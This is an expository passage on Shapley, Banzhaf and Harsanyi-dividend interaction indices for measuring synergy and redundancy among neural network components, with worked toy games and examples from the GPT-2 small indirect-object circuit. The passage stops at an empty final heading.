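# Interaction indices for synergy and redundancy among neural network components

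## Network components as players in a cooperative game

An interaction index measures how far the joint effect of several parts of a system departs from the sum of their separate effects. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can achieve together and how to divide the proceeds. Machine-learning researchers first used it to explain predictions, treating the features of an input, such as words or pixels, as the players and the model's output as the proceeds. More recently they have applied it to parts of the network itself. If switching off either of two parts alone lowers the model's score by 1 point, switching off both may lower it by 2 points, or 1, or 10. An interaction index measures the difference between that joint drop and the 2 points expected from adding the separate drops.

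A component here is any part of a network that an analyst can switch off separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature.

### The indirect object task

The standard test case is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its 12 layers add to that vector in turn. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The model uses the final vector to compute a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token.

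Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

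### Ablation

To find out what an attention head contributes, an analyst runs the model without it. A trained network has no built-in way to leave out a head, so the analyst replaces the head's output with something uninformative and runs the rest of the model as usual. This is called ablation, and there are three common kinds.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues point out that later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they got noisy results with zero ablation.

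Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes the information that varies between prompts (which name the head passes on) and keeps what stays constant (the fact that it passes on a name). The amount of information removed therefore depends on the reference set. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still retain the information that a name occurred twice. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences of the same grammatical form with three unrelated names.

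Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt, for example the same sentence with all the names changed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer methods of this kind to zero and mean ablation. Comparing two prompts that differ in only one way lets an analyst isolate the parts of the model that process that difference, and activations from a real prompt tend to keep the model closer to its normal range.

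### Value and damage

Let N be the set of all n components under study. A coalition S is the set of components left intact while the analyst ablates the others. The value function v(S) is the model's score on the task in that state; for IOI it is the logit difference averaged over prompts. The damage from ablating a set A in the intact model is

d(A) = v(N) − v(N∖A).

Damage is positive if the model got worse and negative if it got better. Parts of the network outside N stay on throughout. In the IOI experiments, only the heads are players, so v(∅) is the value of the network with every head ablated and the MLP layers still running.

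Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, which they call the circuit, that are mainly responsible for the model's performance on IOI. When they ablated all the other heads, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, a damage of 0.46. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with resample ablation on 1,000 prompts and got a damage of 1.44 for the heads outside the circuit. The gap has no single cause, because the set-ups differ in more than the kind of ablation. For example, Wang and colleagues also ablated circuit heads at token positions where they saw no role for them. The gap still shows that a value function depends on the experimental procedure as well as the model.

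Ablating more heads can also do less damage. In the 2026 experiment, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Once the circuit heads are ablated, the remaining heads push the model toward the wrong name, so ablating them too raises the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues sort the circuit heads into seven roles. In the table below, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads numbered from zero. The last column gives the damage that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured for each head alone, in the same order as the heads.

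| Role | Heads | Function on "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" | Damage, one head at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about "John" to the token after its first mention | 0.06, 0.45 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where | 0.18, 0.17, 0.54 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | give the same signal, using the output of the Previous Token heads | 1.08, 0.11, 0.38, 0.44 |
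| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the Name Movers' attention away from "John" | 0.51, 0.99, 1.21, 0.96 |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output | −0.47, 0.29, 0.38 |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the score of the name they attend to | −1.25, −0.83 |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.7, 10.6, 10.1, 10.10, 10.2, 11.9, 9.0, 11.2 | matter little normally; partly replace ablated Name Movers | 0.34, 0.18, 0.11, 0.11, 0.05, 0.05, −0.02, −0.36 |

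The entries for the Name Movers are odd because these heads write the answer, yet ablating any one of them does little harm to the score, and ablating head 9.6 improves it.

### Three small games

A model with 144 heads has 2^144 coalitions, about 2 × 10^43, which is too many to tabulate the value function. The definitions can be checked by hand on small artificial games, including two with only two heads. In the AND game, the model succeeds (v = 1) only if heads 1 and 2 are both intact. In the OR game, it succeeds if at least one of them is intact.

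| Intact heads S | AND: v(S) | OR: v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 0 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

The game MAJORITY has three heads, and the model succeeds if at least two are intact.

| Intact heads S | MAJORITY: v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| {1}, {2} or {3} | 0 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 |

Most searches for important components begin by ablating one head from the intact model. In AND, d({1}) = v({1,2}) − v({2}) = 1 − 0 = 1, and head 2 gives the same result. Each head appears to carry the entire score, and the two damages add up to 2 although the intact model scores only 1. In OR, d({1}) = 1 − 1 = 0, and head 2 gives the same result. An analyst who stopped there would conclude that neither head matters, even though ablating both destroys the behaviour. In MAJORITY, ablating any single head also causes zero damage.

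The result reverses if both heads start out ablated, because restoring one of them then recovers the full score in OR and nothing in AND. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching experiments. They explain that corrupting one part at a time finds the members of an AND but misses those of an OR, while restoring one part at a time does the opposite.

### The Shapley value

The effect of a head thus depends on its context, the set of other components that are intact at the time. Lloyd Shapley's solution of 1953 was to average over contexts. The Shapley value of component i is

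φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the change in the score when i joins the coalition S. The weights make the formula equal to the average of this change over all orders in which the components can be switched on one at a time. This average is the only way of scoring individual players that satisfies four conditions: the scores are linear in v, players that affect v identically get equal scores, a player that never changes v gets zero, and the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is called efficiency (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022, *Faith-Shap*).

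Researchers have computed Shapley values for components of several sizes. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies them to neural units. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies them to the query, key and value inputs of a single attention head, which form only eight coalitions. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) treated the attention heads of the multilingual model XLM-R as players and estimated their values by sampling random orders. Removing the heads with negative values raised accuracy on a sentence-inference test from 84.1% to 85.1% in English and from 73.5% to 77.2% in Chinese, without retraining.

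Shapley values can be computed exactly when there are few players. Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 47 and evaluated all 256 coalitions of their eight heads. The damage from ablating one head at a time had a correlation of 0.84 with the exact Shapley values, so single-head ablation was a fair guide to the Shapley values in this setting but could not replace them.

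Averaging over contexts hides how the heads' contributions depend on one another. In AND, head 1 contributes 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so φ_1 = 1/2. In OR, it contributes 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so φ_1 is again 1/2. Two heads that are both required therefore get the same scores as two heads when either is enough. (In MAJORITY, each head gets 1/3.) The Shapley value divides up the total correctly, but no score for single heads that depends only on this average can recover the missing information.

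### The second difference

To recover that dependence, compare the marginal contribution of one component with and without the other. For components i and j in a context S that contains neither, the second difference is

Δ_{i,j} v(S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S).

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes the interaction between components i and j as the marginal contribution of i when j is present minus its marginal contribution when j is absent. Swapping i and j does not change the value. For components that help the task, a positive value means synergy (together they contribute more than the sum of their separate contributions) and a negative value means redundancy (each contributes less when the other is present).

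AND has a second difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and OR has 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the second difference distinguishes two games that have the same Shapley values. In MAJORITY, the second difference for heads 1 and 2 is +1 when head 3 is ablated and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when head 3 is intact. A pair of heads can therefore be synergistic in one context and redundant in another, and any index that reports one number per pair has to be based on one context or an average over several.

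The same construction extends to any set T of components outside S:

Δ_T v(S) = Σ_{L⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|L|} v(S∪L).

The sum runs over all subsets L of T, adding the value when T∖L has an even number of members and subtracting it when the number is odd. For a single component, the sum is the marginal contribution, and for two it is the second difference. Tsai and colleagues call the sum the discrete derivative and obtain it recursively, adding one component at a time and subtracting the result without that component from the result with it. The number of components in T is the order of the interaction, and computing the derivative once requires evaluating the network in 2^|T| settings. For all three heads of MAJORITY, starting with every head off, the derivative is 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2, which is also the change in the pair's second difference (from +1 to −1) when head 3 is switched on. When S =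 ∅, the discrete derivatives are the Harsanyi dividends of game theory.

When every other component is intact, three ablation experiments yield the second difference, because the formula then reduces to

Δ_{i,j} v(N∖{i,j}) = d({i}) + d({j}) − d({i,j}).

In the IOI circuit, ablating Induction head 5.5 alone lowers the value by 1.08, and ablating S-Inhibition head 8.6 alone lowers it by 1.21. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured an interaction of magnitude 0.50 between the two heads, so ablating both lowers the value by about 1.79, which is less than the sum of the separate effects. The second difference is +0.50, a synergy. This fits the circuit's wiring, since head 8.6 passes on the signal that head 5.5 supplies and removing either makes the other less useful. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report the interaction as −0.50 because they define it with damage instead of value. *The Representational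 Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), which uses a different measure and mean ablation, also ranks Induction with S-Inhibition as the most synergistic combination of roles in a ten-head version of the circuit.

The early MLP layers of the same model showed redundancy on another task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating MLP1 reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107. The second difference is −0.216. It is negative because each layer partly compensates when the other is removed, so the sum of the two separate reductions understates the pair's joint contribution.

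### From input features to components

These formulas do not depend on what the players are, so the same formulas apply to both input features and components, but with a different value function.

Deleting a word from a prompt also requires choosing what replaces it, and Tsai and colleagues note that there are many ways to turn a model and an input into a game. The choice is harder inside a network because an activation has no natural missing state, and mixing activations from two prompts may put the network in a state that no input would produce. Yang ran the games under mean ablation, zero ablation and a form of resampling that gives each example the activation of another example from the same data split. Yang notes that evaluating every coalition removes sampling error, but that the result still depends on the choice of players, score and replacement, and that scores can change in size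 with the ablation method.

Unlike the words of a prompt, the components of a transformer also run in order. Deleting a word leaves the other words unchanged, but later components read what earlier ones wrote. If head 5.5 is ablated, head 8.6 receives a weaker signal and writes something else, even though it is intact. An "intact" component is therefore one that is free to compute, though its output may change. This is why head 5.5 can show a damage of 1.08 without ever writing a name to the output. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, they lost only 5% of the logit difference because later backup heads changed what they wrote.

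Reading in sequence also creates interactions between components, even when each component's operation is linear. If a model's output is a weighted sum of its input features, and deleting a feature sets it to zero, every second difference is zero, so the features don't interact. Suppose instead that one component writes the number 1 and a second copies whatever it reads from the first to the output. Under zero ablation, the output is 1 if both components are intact and 0 otherwise, which is the AND game.

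Finally, a feature explanation usually concerns one prediction on one input, whereas component scores are usually averages over many prompts. The second difference of an average is the average of the second differences, so opposite interactions can cancel. Suppose two heads form an AND on half of the prompts and an OR on the other half. The averaged values are 0 with neither head, 1/2 with either one and 1 with both, and the second difference is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0. The heads look independent on average, even though they interact on every prompt.

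A component's contribution can vary widely between inputs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues inserted the normal output of each of a circuit's 26 heads into runs on prompts with changed names. For 22 of the heads, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts exceeded its mean. Held and Yang scored each coalition by accuracy on 512 examples per language. They found that one head in the sixth layer of XLM-R had a positive Shapley value on Swahili and a strongly negative one on each of the other 14 languages.

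## Harsanyi dividends and the Möbius transform

The second difference of two components changes with the context. A Harsanyi dividend avoids this by fixing the context. It starts from the network with every component ablated, and credits a set T only with what T adds beyond all its proper subsets:

m(T) = Σ_{L⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|L|} v(L).

This is the discrete derivative Δ_T v(S) with S = ∅. For the smallest sets it gives m(∅) = v(∅), m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅) and m({i,j}) = v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). The inverse formula recovers the value of any coalition by adding up the dividends of all its subsets:

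v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} m(T).

In AND, each head alone scores 0, so m({1}) = m({2}) = 0 and the pair gets m({1,2}) = 1. In OR, each head alone gives the full score, so m({1}) = m({2}) = 1. These add up to 2, but the intact model scores only 1, so the pair's dividend is −1. In MAJORITY, single heads get 0 and each of the three pairs gets 1. The pairs add up to 3, but the intact model scores 1, so the triple gets 1 − 3 = −2.

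### Why the expansion is exact and unique

We can check the inverse formula by substituting the definition of m(T) into it and adding up the coefficients of each v(L). Each v(L) appears once for every set T with L ⊆ T ⊆ S, and its sign is (−1)^j when T has j more members than L. If S has k more members than L, there are C(k, j) such sets for each j, so the total coefficient of v(L) is Σ_j (−1)^j C(k, j) = (1 − 1)^k. This is 1 when k = 0, meaning L = S, and 0 otherwise, so the sum equals v(S).

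The dividends m(S) are the only numbers that satisfy the inverse formula for every S. For the empty set, the formula gives m(∅) = v(∅). It then determines m for each single component, then for each pair, and so on up to the full set N.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, apply dividends to the words of a sentence. They call a set of scores faithful if it reproduces the model's output on all 2^n masked versions of the input. Dividends are faithful in this sense for every model, and would be even for a table of random numbers, because they only rewrite 2^n values as 2^n other values. Faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a dividend corresponds to a mechanism. Dividends help a reader only if most of them are close to zero, as *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*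 (2024) reports for the input features of trained networks.

### Pure interactions

The unanimity game of a set T has value 1 if every member of T is intact and 0 otherwise. AND, for example, is the unanimity game of {1, 2}. The only non-zero dividend of such a game is m(T) = 1. By the inverse formula, any value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with the dividends as weights. In this sense a dividend measures a "pure" interaction, one that needs all members of T and contains nothing that a smaller set could produce. In Li and Zhang's example, "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that contribution.

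A second difference, by contrast, usually mixes several pure interactions. For any T and any context S outside it,

Δ_T v(S) = Σ_{U⊆S} m(T∪U).

This explains the change of sign in MAJORITY. With head 3 ablated, the second difference of heads 1 and 2 is the pair's dividend, +1. With head 3 intact, the triple's dividend of −2 is added, giving 1 − 2 = −1.

The name comes from John Harsanyi's work on bargaining, in particular his 1963 paper on a simplified bargaining model for games with n players. In his model each coalition pays a dividend to its members, and a player's final payoff is the sum of the dividends received. If every coalition splits its dividend equally, each player ends up with the Shapley value:

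φ_i = Σ_{T∋i} m(T) / |T|.

In OR this gives each head 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and in MAJORITY it gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3. A year later, Gian-Carlo Rota published a general rule for inverting sums over partially ordered sets. It covers both the Möbius function of number theory, which recovers a function of whole numbers from its sums over divisors, and the alternating signs above, which recover m from its sums over subsets. This is why the step from v to m is also called the Möbius transform.

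### Counting from the intact model

Computing m({i,j}) for two heads of GPT-2 small requires runs in which at most two of the 144 heads are intact. A network in that state is a poor guide to how the heads work normally. Ablation studies usually start from the intact model and remove a few components, and for that purpose the same formula applies to damage:

m_d(T) = Σ_{A⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|A|} d(A), with inverse d(A) = Σ_{T⊆A} m_d(T).

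This is the damage dividend. For one component it is simply the damage from ablating that component, and for two it is d({i,j}) − d({i}) − d({j}), the damage from ablating both beyond the sum of the separate damages. To express it in terms of v, substitute d(A) = v(N) − v(N∖A). The constant v(N) cancels for every non-empty T, which leaves

m_d(T) = −Σ_{A⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|A|} v(N∖A).

| Game | Dividends: single, pair, triple | Damage dividends: single, pair, triple |
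|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |
| OR | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| MAJORITY | 0, 1, −2 | 0, 1, −2 |

AND and OR swap when we measure the damage from ablation instead of the score. If the score requires both of two heads (an AND), ablating either one removes the full score and ablating the other removes nothing more, so the damage follows an OR. MAJORITY remains MAJORITY under this swap.

Replacing each ablated set A by the part of T that stays intact shows how the damage dividend relates to the discrete derivative:

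m_d(T) = (−1)^{|T|+1} Δ_T v(N∖T) = (−1)^{|T|+1} Σ_{U⊇T} m(U).

If the game has only two components, the context N∖T is empty for the pair, and the damage dividend is the ordinary dividend with its sign reversed: m_d({1,2}) = −m({1,2}). With more components, the damage dividend of a pair is the negative of the second difference measured with all other components intact. In MAJORITY, both dividends of a pair are +1 because the third head changes the sign of the second difference. Flipping the sign of a pair's ordinary dividend therefore doesn't generally give its damage dividend.

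### One sum under three names

Researchers have defined the damage dividend at least three times under different names. Li and Zhang call it the OR interaction, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it the cross-interaction, xINT. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, write it as I_T and use it to study heads that take over when others fail. The table gives each definition for a non-empty set T (two or more components for xINT) and the substitution that turns it into m_d(T).

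| Name | Definition | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| OR interaction | −Σ_{L⊆T} (−1)^{\|T\|−\|L\|} v(N∖L) | none needed |
| xINT(T) | −Σ_{R⊆T} (−1)^{\|T\|−\|R\|} Y(R), where Y(R) is the output with R patched | Y(R) = v(N∖R) |
| I_T | Σ_{A⊆T} (−1)^{\|T\|−\|A\|} δz_A, where δz_A is the change in the logits from ablating A | δz_A = d(A) |

In the last substitution, δz_A is a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so I_T is too. Subtracting the wrong name's entry of I_T from the right name's gives the damage dividend of the logit difference. This works because the logit difference is linear in the logits, and it fails for probabilities and accuracy because they are not.

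The three definitions apply the same formula to different tables of values. Li and Zhang mask words, Vaidyanathan and colleagues insert activations from another prompt, and Gong and colleagues ablate heads. The last two procedures could produce different numbers even for the same heads.

The name "OR interaction" may look odd for a quantity that depends on ablating every member of T. It makes sense once the expansion counts intact components. By definition v(S) = v(N) − d(N∖S), and d(N∖S) is the sum of the damage dividends of all sets that are completely ablated. What remains is

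v(S) = v(∅) + Σ_{T∩S≠∅} m_d(T),

so a set contributes as long as at least one of its members is intact. In Li and Zhang's example, "boring" and "disappointing" each make a film review negative, and the effect disappears only if both words are masked.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the inverse formula to split the damage from ablating several heads into the damage from ablating each head alone plus the cross-interactions of all subsets of two or more heads. Their experiment on the IOI task can serve as a real two-player example, with the 26 circuit heads as one player and the remaining 118 heads as the other.

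| | Circuit heads | Other heads | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend (starting with all heads ablated) | 2.24 | −1.08 | +2.52 |
| Damage dividend (starting with all heads intact) | 4.75 | 1.44 | −2.52 |

Apart from rounding, each row adds up to the 3.68 points of logit difference that separate the intact model from the one without heads. But the other heads look harmful in one row and helpful in the other. Restoring them to a network without heads lowers the score by 1.08, while removing them from the intact model lowers it by 1.44. The interaction of 2.52 is the difference between their contributions in the two settings, +1.44 and −1.08. Ablating all heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so the interaction does not come from a few unusual sentences.

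Gong and colleagues exploit the same algebra to save runs. Suppose an analyst removes a set P of heads and asks how much more damage the ablation of a further head u now does than it did in the intact model. The answer is a sum of damage dividends:

[d(P∪{u}) − d(P)] − d({u}) = Σ_{∅≠R⊆P} m_d(R∪{u}).

If P has three heads, the right side contains seven dividends. Computing them individually would take 16 ablation settings, while computing the left side takes four. However, the left side gives only their sum, in which dividends with opposite signs cancel.

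### Other exact expansions

Either the ordinary or the damage dividends can give the shorter description, depending on the network. Suppose a score is the sum of an AND of heads 1 and 2 and an OR of heads 3 and 4. It has four non-zero ordinary dividends and four non-zero damage dividends, but a mixed description needs only two terms, one AND and one OR. Li and Zhang look for such descriptions by splitting v into two parts, expanding one in ordinary dividends and the other in damage dividends, and choosing the split that gives the smallest sum of the dividends' absolute values. They also allow a small error on each masked input, for example 5% of |v(N) − v(∅)|, to shorten the description further.

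With mixing, the decomposition is no longer unique. If no error is allowed, every split reproduces the model's output exactly, so which interactions appear depends on the preference for a short list. That preference may be sensible, but the outputs alone do not determine which split to choose.

A third exact expansion takes neither extreme as its starting point. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use the Fourier transform

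F(T) = 2^{−n} Σ_{S⊆N} (−1)^{|S∩T|} v(S),

in which every coefficient draws on all 2^n coalitions and F(∅) is their average value. For the pair, it gives +1/4 in AND and −1/4 in OR. The Fourier terms are orthogonal, so dropping a small coefficient adds only a small mean squared error. Dividends offer no such protection. If an analyst keeps the single heads and pairs of MAJORITY but drops the triple, the expansion predicts a score of 3 for the intact model instead of 1. High-order dividends are also hard to measure, since each one adds and subtracts 2^|T| noisy values.

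### Dividends of joint entropy

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, computed dividends for attention heads using a value function that does not require ablation. The paper builds on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent adjusts its beliefs to lower a quantity called free energy, and treats each head as such an agent. Under simplifying assumptions (deterministic heads, a uniform prior, and observed frequencies in place of beliefs), the free energy of a coalition reduces to the joint entropy of its outputs, apart from the sign and a constant for each head. Joint entropy measures how unpredictable several outputs are when taken together.

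Bouchaffra ran 500 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, through GPT-2, BERT-base and TinyLlama. For each head, Bouchaffra kept only the positions that received the largest attention weight, then estimated the entropy of single heads, pairs and triples within a layer, using the first layer for GPT-2 and BERT.

Under the paper's sign convention, the dividend of a pair of heads is their mutual information, which is never negative. It ranged from about 5.4 to 6.2 in GPT-2 and was close to 6.215 for nearly all pairs in BERT. Every triple that Bouchaffra computed had a negative dividend, for example −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2 of GPT-2. The paper interprets this as higher-order redundancy. Identical heads would produce this pattern. If three heads always attended to the same positions and each had entropy h, every pair would have a dividend of h and the triple would have a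 dividend of −h.

But the sample size may explain these numbers just as well. The largest entropy that an estimate from 500 examples can reach is ln 500, or 6.215, which matches the BERT figure. An estimate reaches this maximum when a head's recorded pattern differs on every example. Two such heads appear to share all their information even if they are unrelated, because either head's pattern identifies the example. The GPT-2 triple also fits this explanation. Head 1 has a lower entropy than the others, and if heads 0 and 2 are at the maximum, the dividend of the triple equals the negative of head 1's entropy, or about −5.4.

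A more basic objection, which a larger sample would not remove, is that an entropy game measures statistical dependence between attention patterns, and its value function does not include the model's answer. In the IOI circuit, Name Movers and Negative Name Movers both attend to "Mary", so their patterns are strongly dependent and the entropy game would treat them as redundant, even though Name Movers raise the score of "Mary" and Negative Name Movers lower it. Dependence between patterns therefore does not show how removing either head would change the output.

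Bouchaffra tested behaviour by pruning attention heads in GPT-2. Each head's score, intended to approximate its Shapley value, was its own entropy plus half its mutual information with each of the other heads in the layer. The score isn't a truncated Shapley value of either the entropy game or its negative, because the two terms have opposite signs in both games. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When up to about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. Random removal was the only comparison, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the interaction terms from that of each head's own entropy.

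## The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The dividend of a pair measures its joint effect when all other components are ablated. The damage dividend measures the same effect when all the others are intact, but with the sign reversed. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both average the discrete derivative Δ_T v(S) over every context S that contains no member of T, including these two extremes. They differ only in how they weight the contexts.

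The Banzhaf interaction index weights all contexts equally. There are n − |T| components outside T, so there are 2^(n−|T|) contexts, and

I_B(T) = (1/2)^(n−|T|) · Σ_{S⊆N∖T} Δ_T v(S).

The Shapley interaction index is

I_Sh(T) = Σ_{S⊆N∖T} [ |S|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |T| + 1)! ] · Δ_T v(S).

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes a random process that produces these weights. The process fuses the members of T into one artificial player, puts all players in random order, and computes the derivative in the context of the players that come before the fused player. The fused player is equally likely to land in any of the n − |T| + 1 positions, so every context size from 0 to n − |T| gets the same total weight.

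The two indices weight contexts very differently in GPT-2 small, where each pair of heads leaves 142 others. The Shapley index gives a total weight of 1/143 to each possible number of intact heads, from 0 to 142. The Banzhaf index weights all subsets equally, and most subsets contain about half of the 142 heads, so more than 95% of its weight falls on contexts with between 59 and 83 intact heads.

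Both formulas become shorter in terms of dividends. The dividend of a larger set S ⊇ T contributes to Δ_T only in contexts that contain all the other members of S. Half of all contexts contain a given component, a quarter contain two given components, and so on. In a random order, the fused player comes after |S| − |T| given components with probability 1/(|S| − |T| + 1). Therefore

I_B(T) = Σ_{S⊇T} (1/2)^(|S|−|T|) m(S) and I_Sh(T) = Σ_{S⊇T} m(S) / (|S| − |T| + 1).

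For a single component, these are the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value.

| Game | Single head, Shapley | Single head, Banzhaf | Pair, both indices | Triple, both indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 1/2 | +1 | none |
| OR | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | none |
| MAJORITY | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | −2 |

In AND and OR, the pair's only context is the empty one, so there is nothing to average. In MAJORITY, both indices weight the pair's two second differences, +1 and −1, by 1/2 each, which gives 0. The dividends give the same answer, 1 + (−2)/2 = 0.

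The two indices can differ for a pair when there are four or more heads. Suppose the model succeeds if at least two of four heads are intact. The second difference of any pair is +1 when both other heads are ablated, −1 when one of them is intact (which can happen in two ways), and 0 when both are intact. The Shapley index is 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 + 0 = 0, while the Banzhaf index is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 0 = −1/4.

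The Shapley result is an instance of a general cancellation. If the score f(k) depends only on the number k of intact heads, the intermediate terms cancel and

I_Sh({i,j}) = { [f(n) − f(n−1)] − [f(1) − f(0)] } / (n − 1).

The index then depends only on what the first and last heads add. It is 0 for every rule of the form "at least k of n heads", unless k is 1 or n.

### Merging two players into one

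*Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, 2006) traces the Shapley interaction index for pairs to Guillermo Owen, who published it in 1972. Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Michel Grabisch extended it to larger sets, and Marc Roubens introduced the Banzhaf version. At the time, the indices were mainly applied to decisions with several criteria, where the criteria are the players.

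Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, gave both indices an axiomatic basis. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before. They cite Owen's 1972 paper, but for something else.

Three of their axioms extend conditions on the Shapley value to interactions. Linearity makes every score a weighted sum of the values v(S). The dummy axiom now also requires that a component have no interaction with others if it adds the same amount in every context. Together, these two axioms make the index a weighted sum of discrete derivatives. Symmetry, the third axiom, means the weights can depend only on the sizes of the sets.

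These three axioms do not uniquely determine the weights. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023) call every index that satisfies them a cardinal interaction index. Grabisch and Roubens narrow the choice with a recursive axiom, which they motivate by merging two players into one.

Suppose an analyst can switch heads i and j on and off only together, so that they form a single player [ij]. The merged player should be worth what i is worth with j permanently ablated, plus what j is worth with i permanently ablated, plus the interaction between them. Rearranged, this is

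I({i,j}) = φ([ij]) − φ(i, with j ablated) − φ(j, with i ablated).

All three values on the right come from games with n − 1 players, and in each game the contexts are the subsets of the same n − 2 other heads. A context S therefore has the same weight in all three. That weight multiplies

[v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S)] − [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)] − [v(S∪{j}) − v(S)],

which is the second difference. If φ is the Shapley value, the result is the Shapley interaction index, and if φ is the Banzhaf value, it is the Banzhaf interaction index. In MAJORITY, heads 1 and 2 merged into one player carry the whole score by themselves, so φ([12]) = 1. With head 2 permanently ablated, heads 1 and 3 form an AND and head 1 is worth 1/2. The same holds for head 2 with head 1 ablated, which gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

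The general axiom applies to a set T of any size. For any member j of T, the interaction of T must equal the interaction of the remaining members with j always intact, minus their interaction with j always ablated. Applying this repeatedly reduces every interaction to scores of single components, so choosing the Shapley or the Banzhaf value for single components determines the interactions of all larger sets.

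Tsai and colleagues object that the recursive axiom is less natural than the others and serves only to make the index unique. Fujimoto and colleagues call it "tailor-made". The objection is persuasive for neural networks. The dummy axiom has an obvious purpose, because anyone studying a model would want a head that never affects the score to have no interactions. But the discrete derivative is already recursive within any fixed context, so the recursive axiom adds only a rule that ties the context weights for triples to those for pairs and single heads. No ablation result could support or contradict that rule. The merging formula for a pair is easier to defend, because a merged player is two heads that an analyst always ablates together.

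Fujimoto and colleagues replace the recursive axiom with one based on partnerships. A partnership is a set of players that has no effect unless all of them are present, like the two heads in AND. Their axiom requires the interaction within a partnership to equal the value of the partnership merged into one player. This is easier to interpret than the recursive axiom, but they prove that the two are equivalent when the index is linear, symmetric and satisfies a version of the dummy axiom for partnerships. The new axiom therefore justifies the same two indices and gives an analyst no new reason to choose between them.

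Merging provides one such reason. The Banzhaf values of two players always add up to the Banzhaf value of the merged player. In MAJORITY, heads 1 and 2 have Banzhaf values of 1/2 each, and the merged player has a value of 1. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each, but the merged player's Shapley value is also 1. Banzhaf interactions add up in the same way, so the interaction of head 3 with the merged player [12] is the sum of its interactions with heads 1 and 2. An analyst can treat a layer of GPT-2 small as one player or as 12 heads, and this property keeps the results at the two levels consistent. However, the Banzhaf values of single components do not generally add up to v(N) − v(∅), and neither the Shapley nor the Banzhaf interaction index divides that total among the components and their interactions.

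### What a zero means

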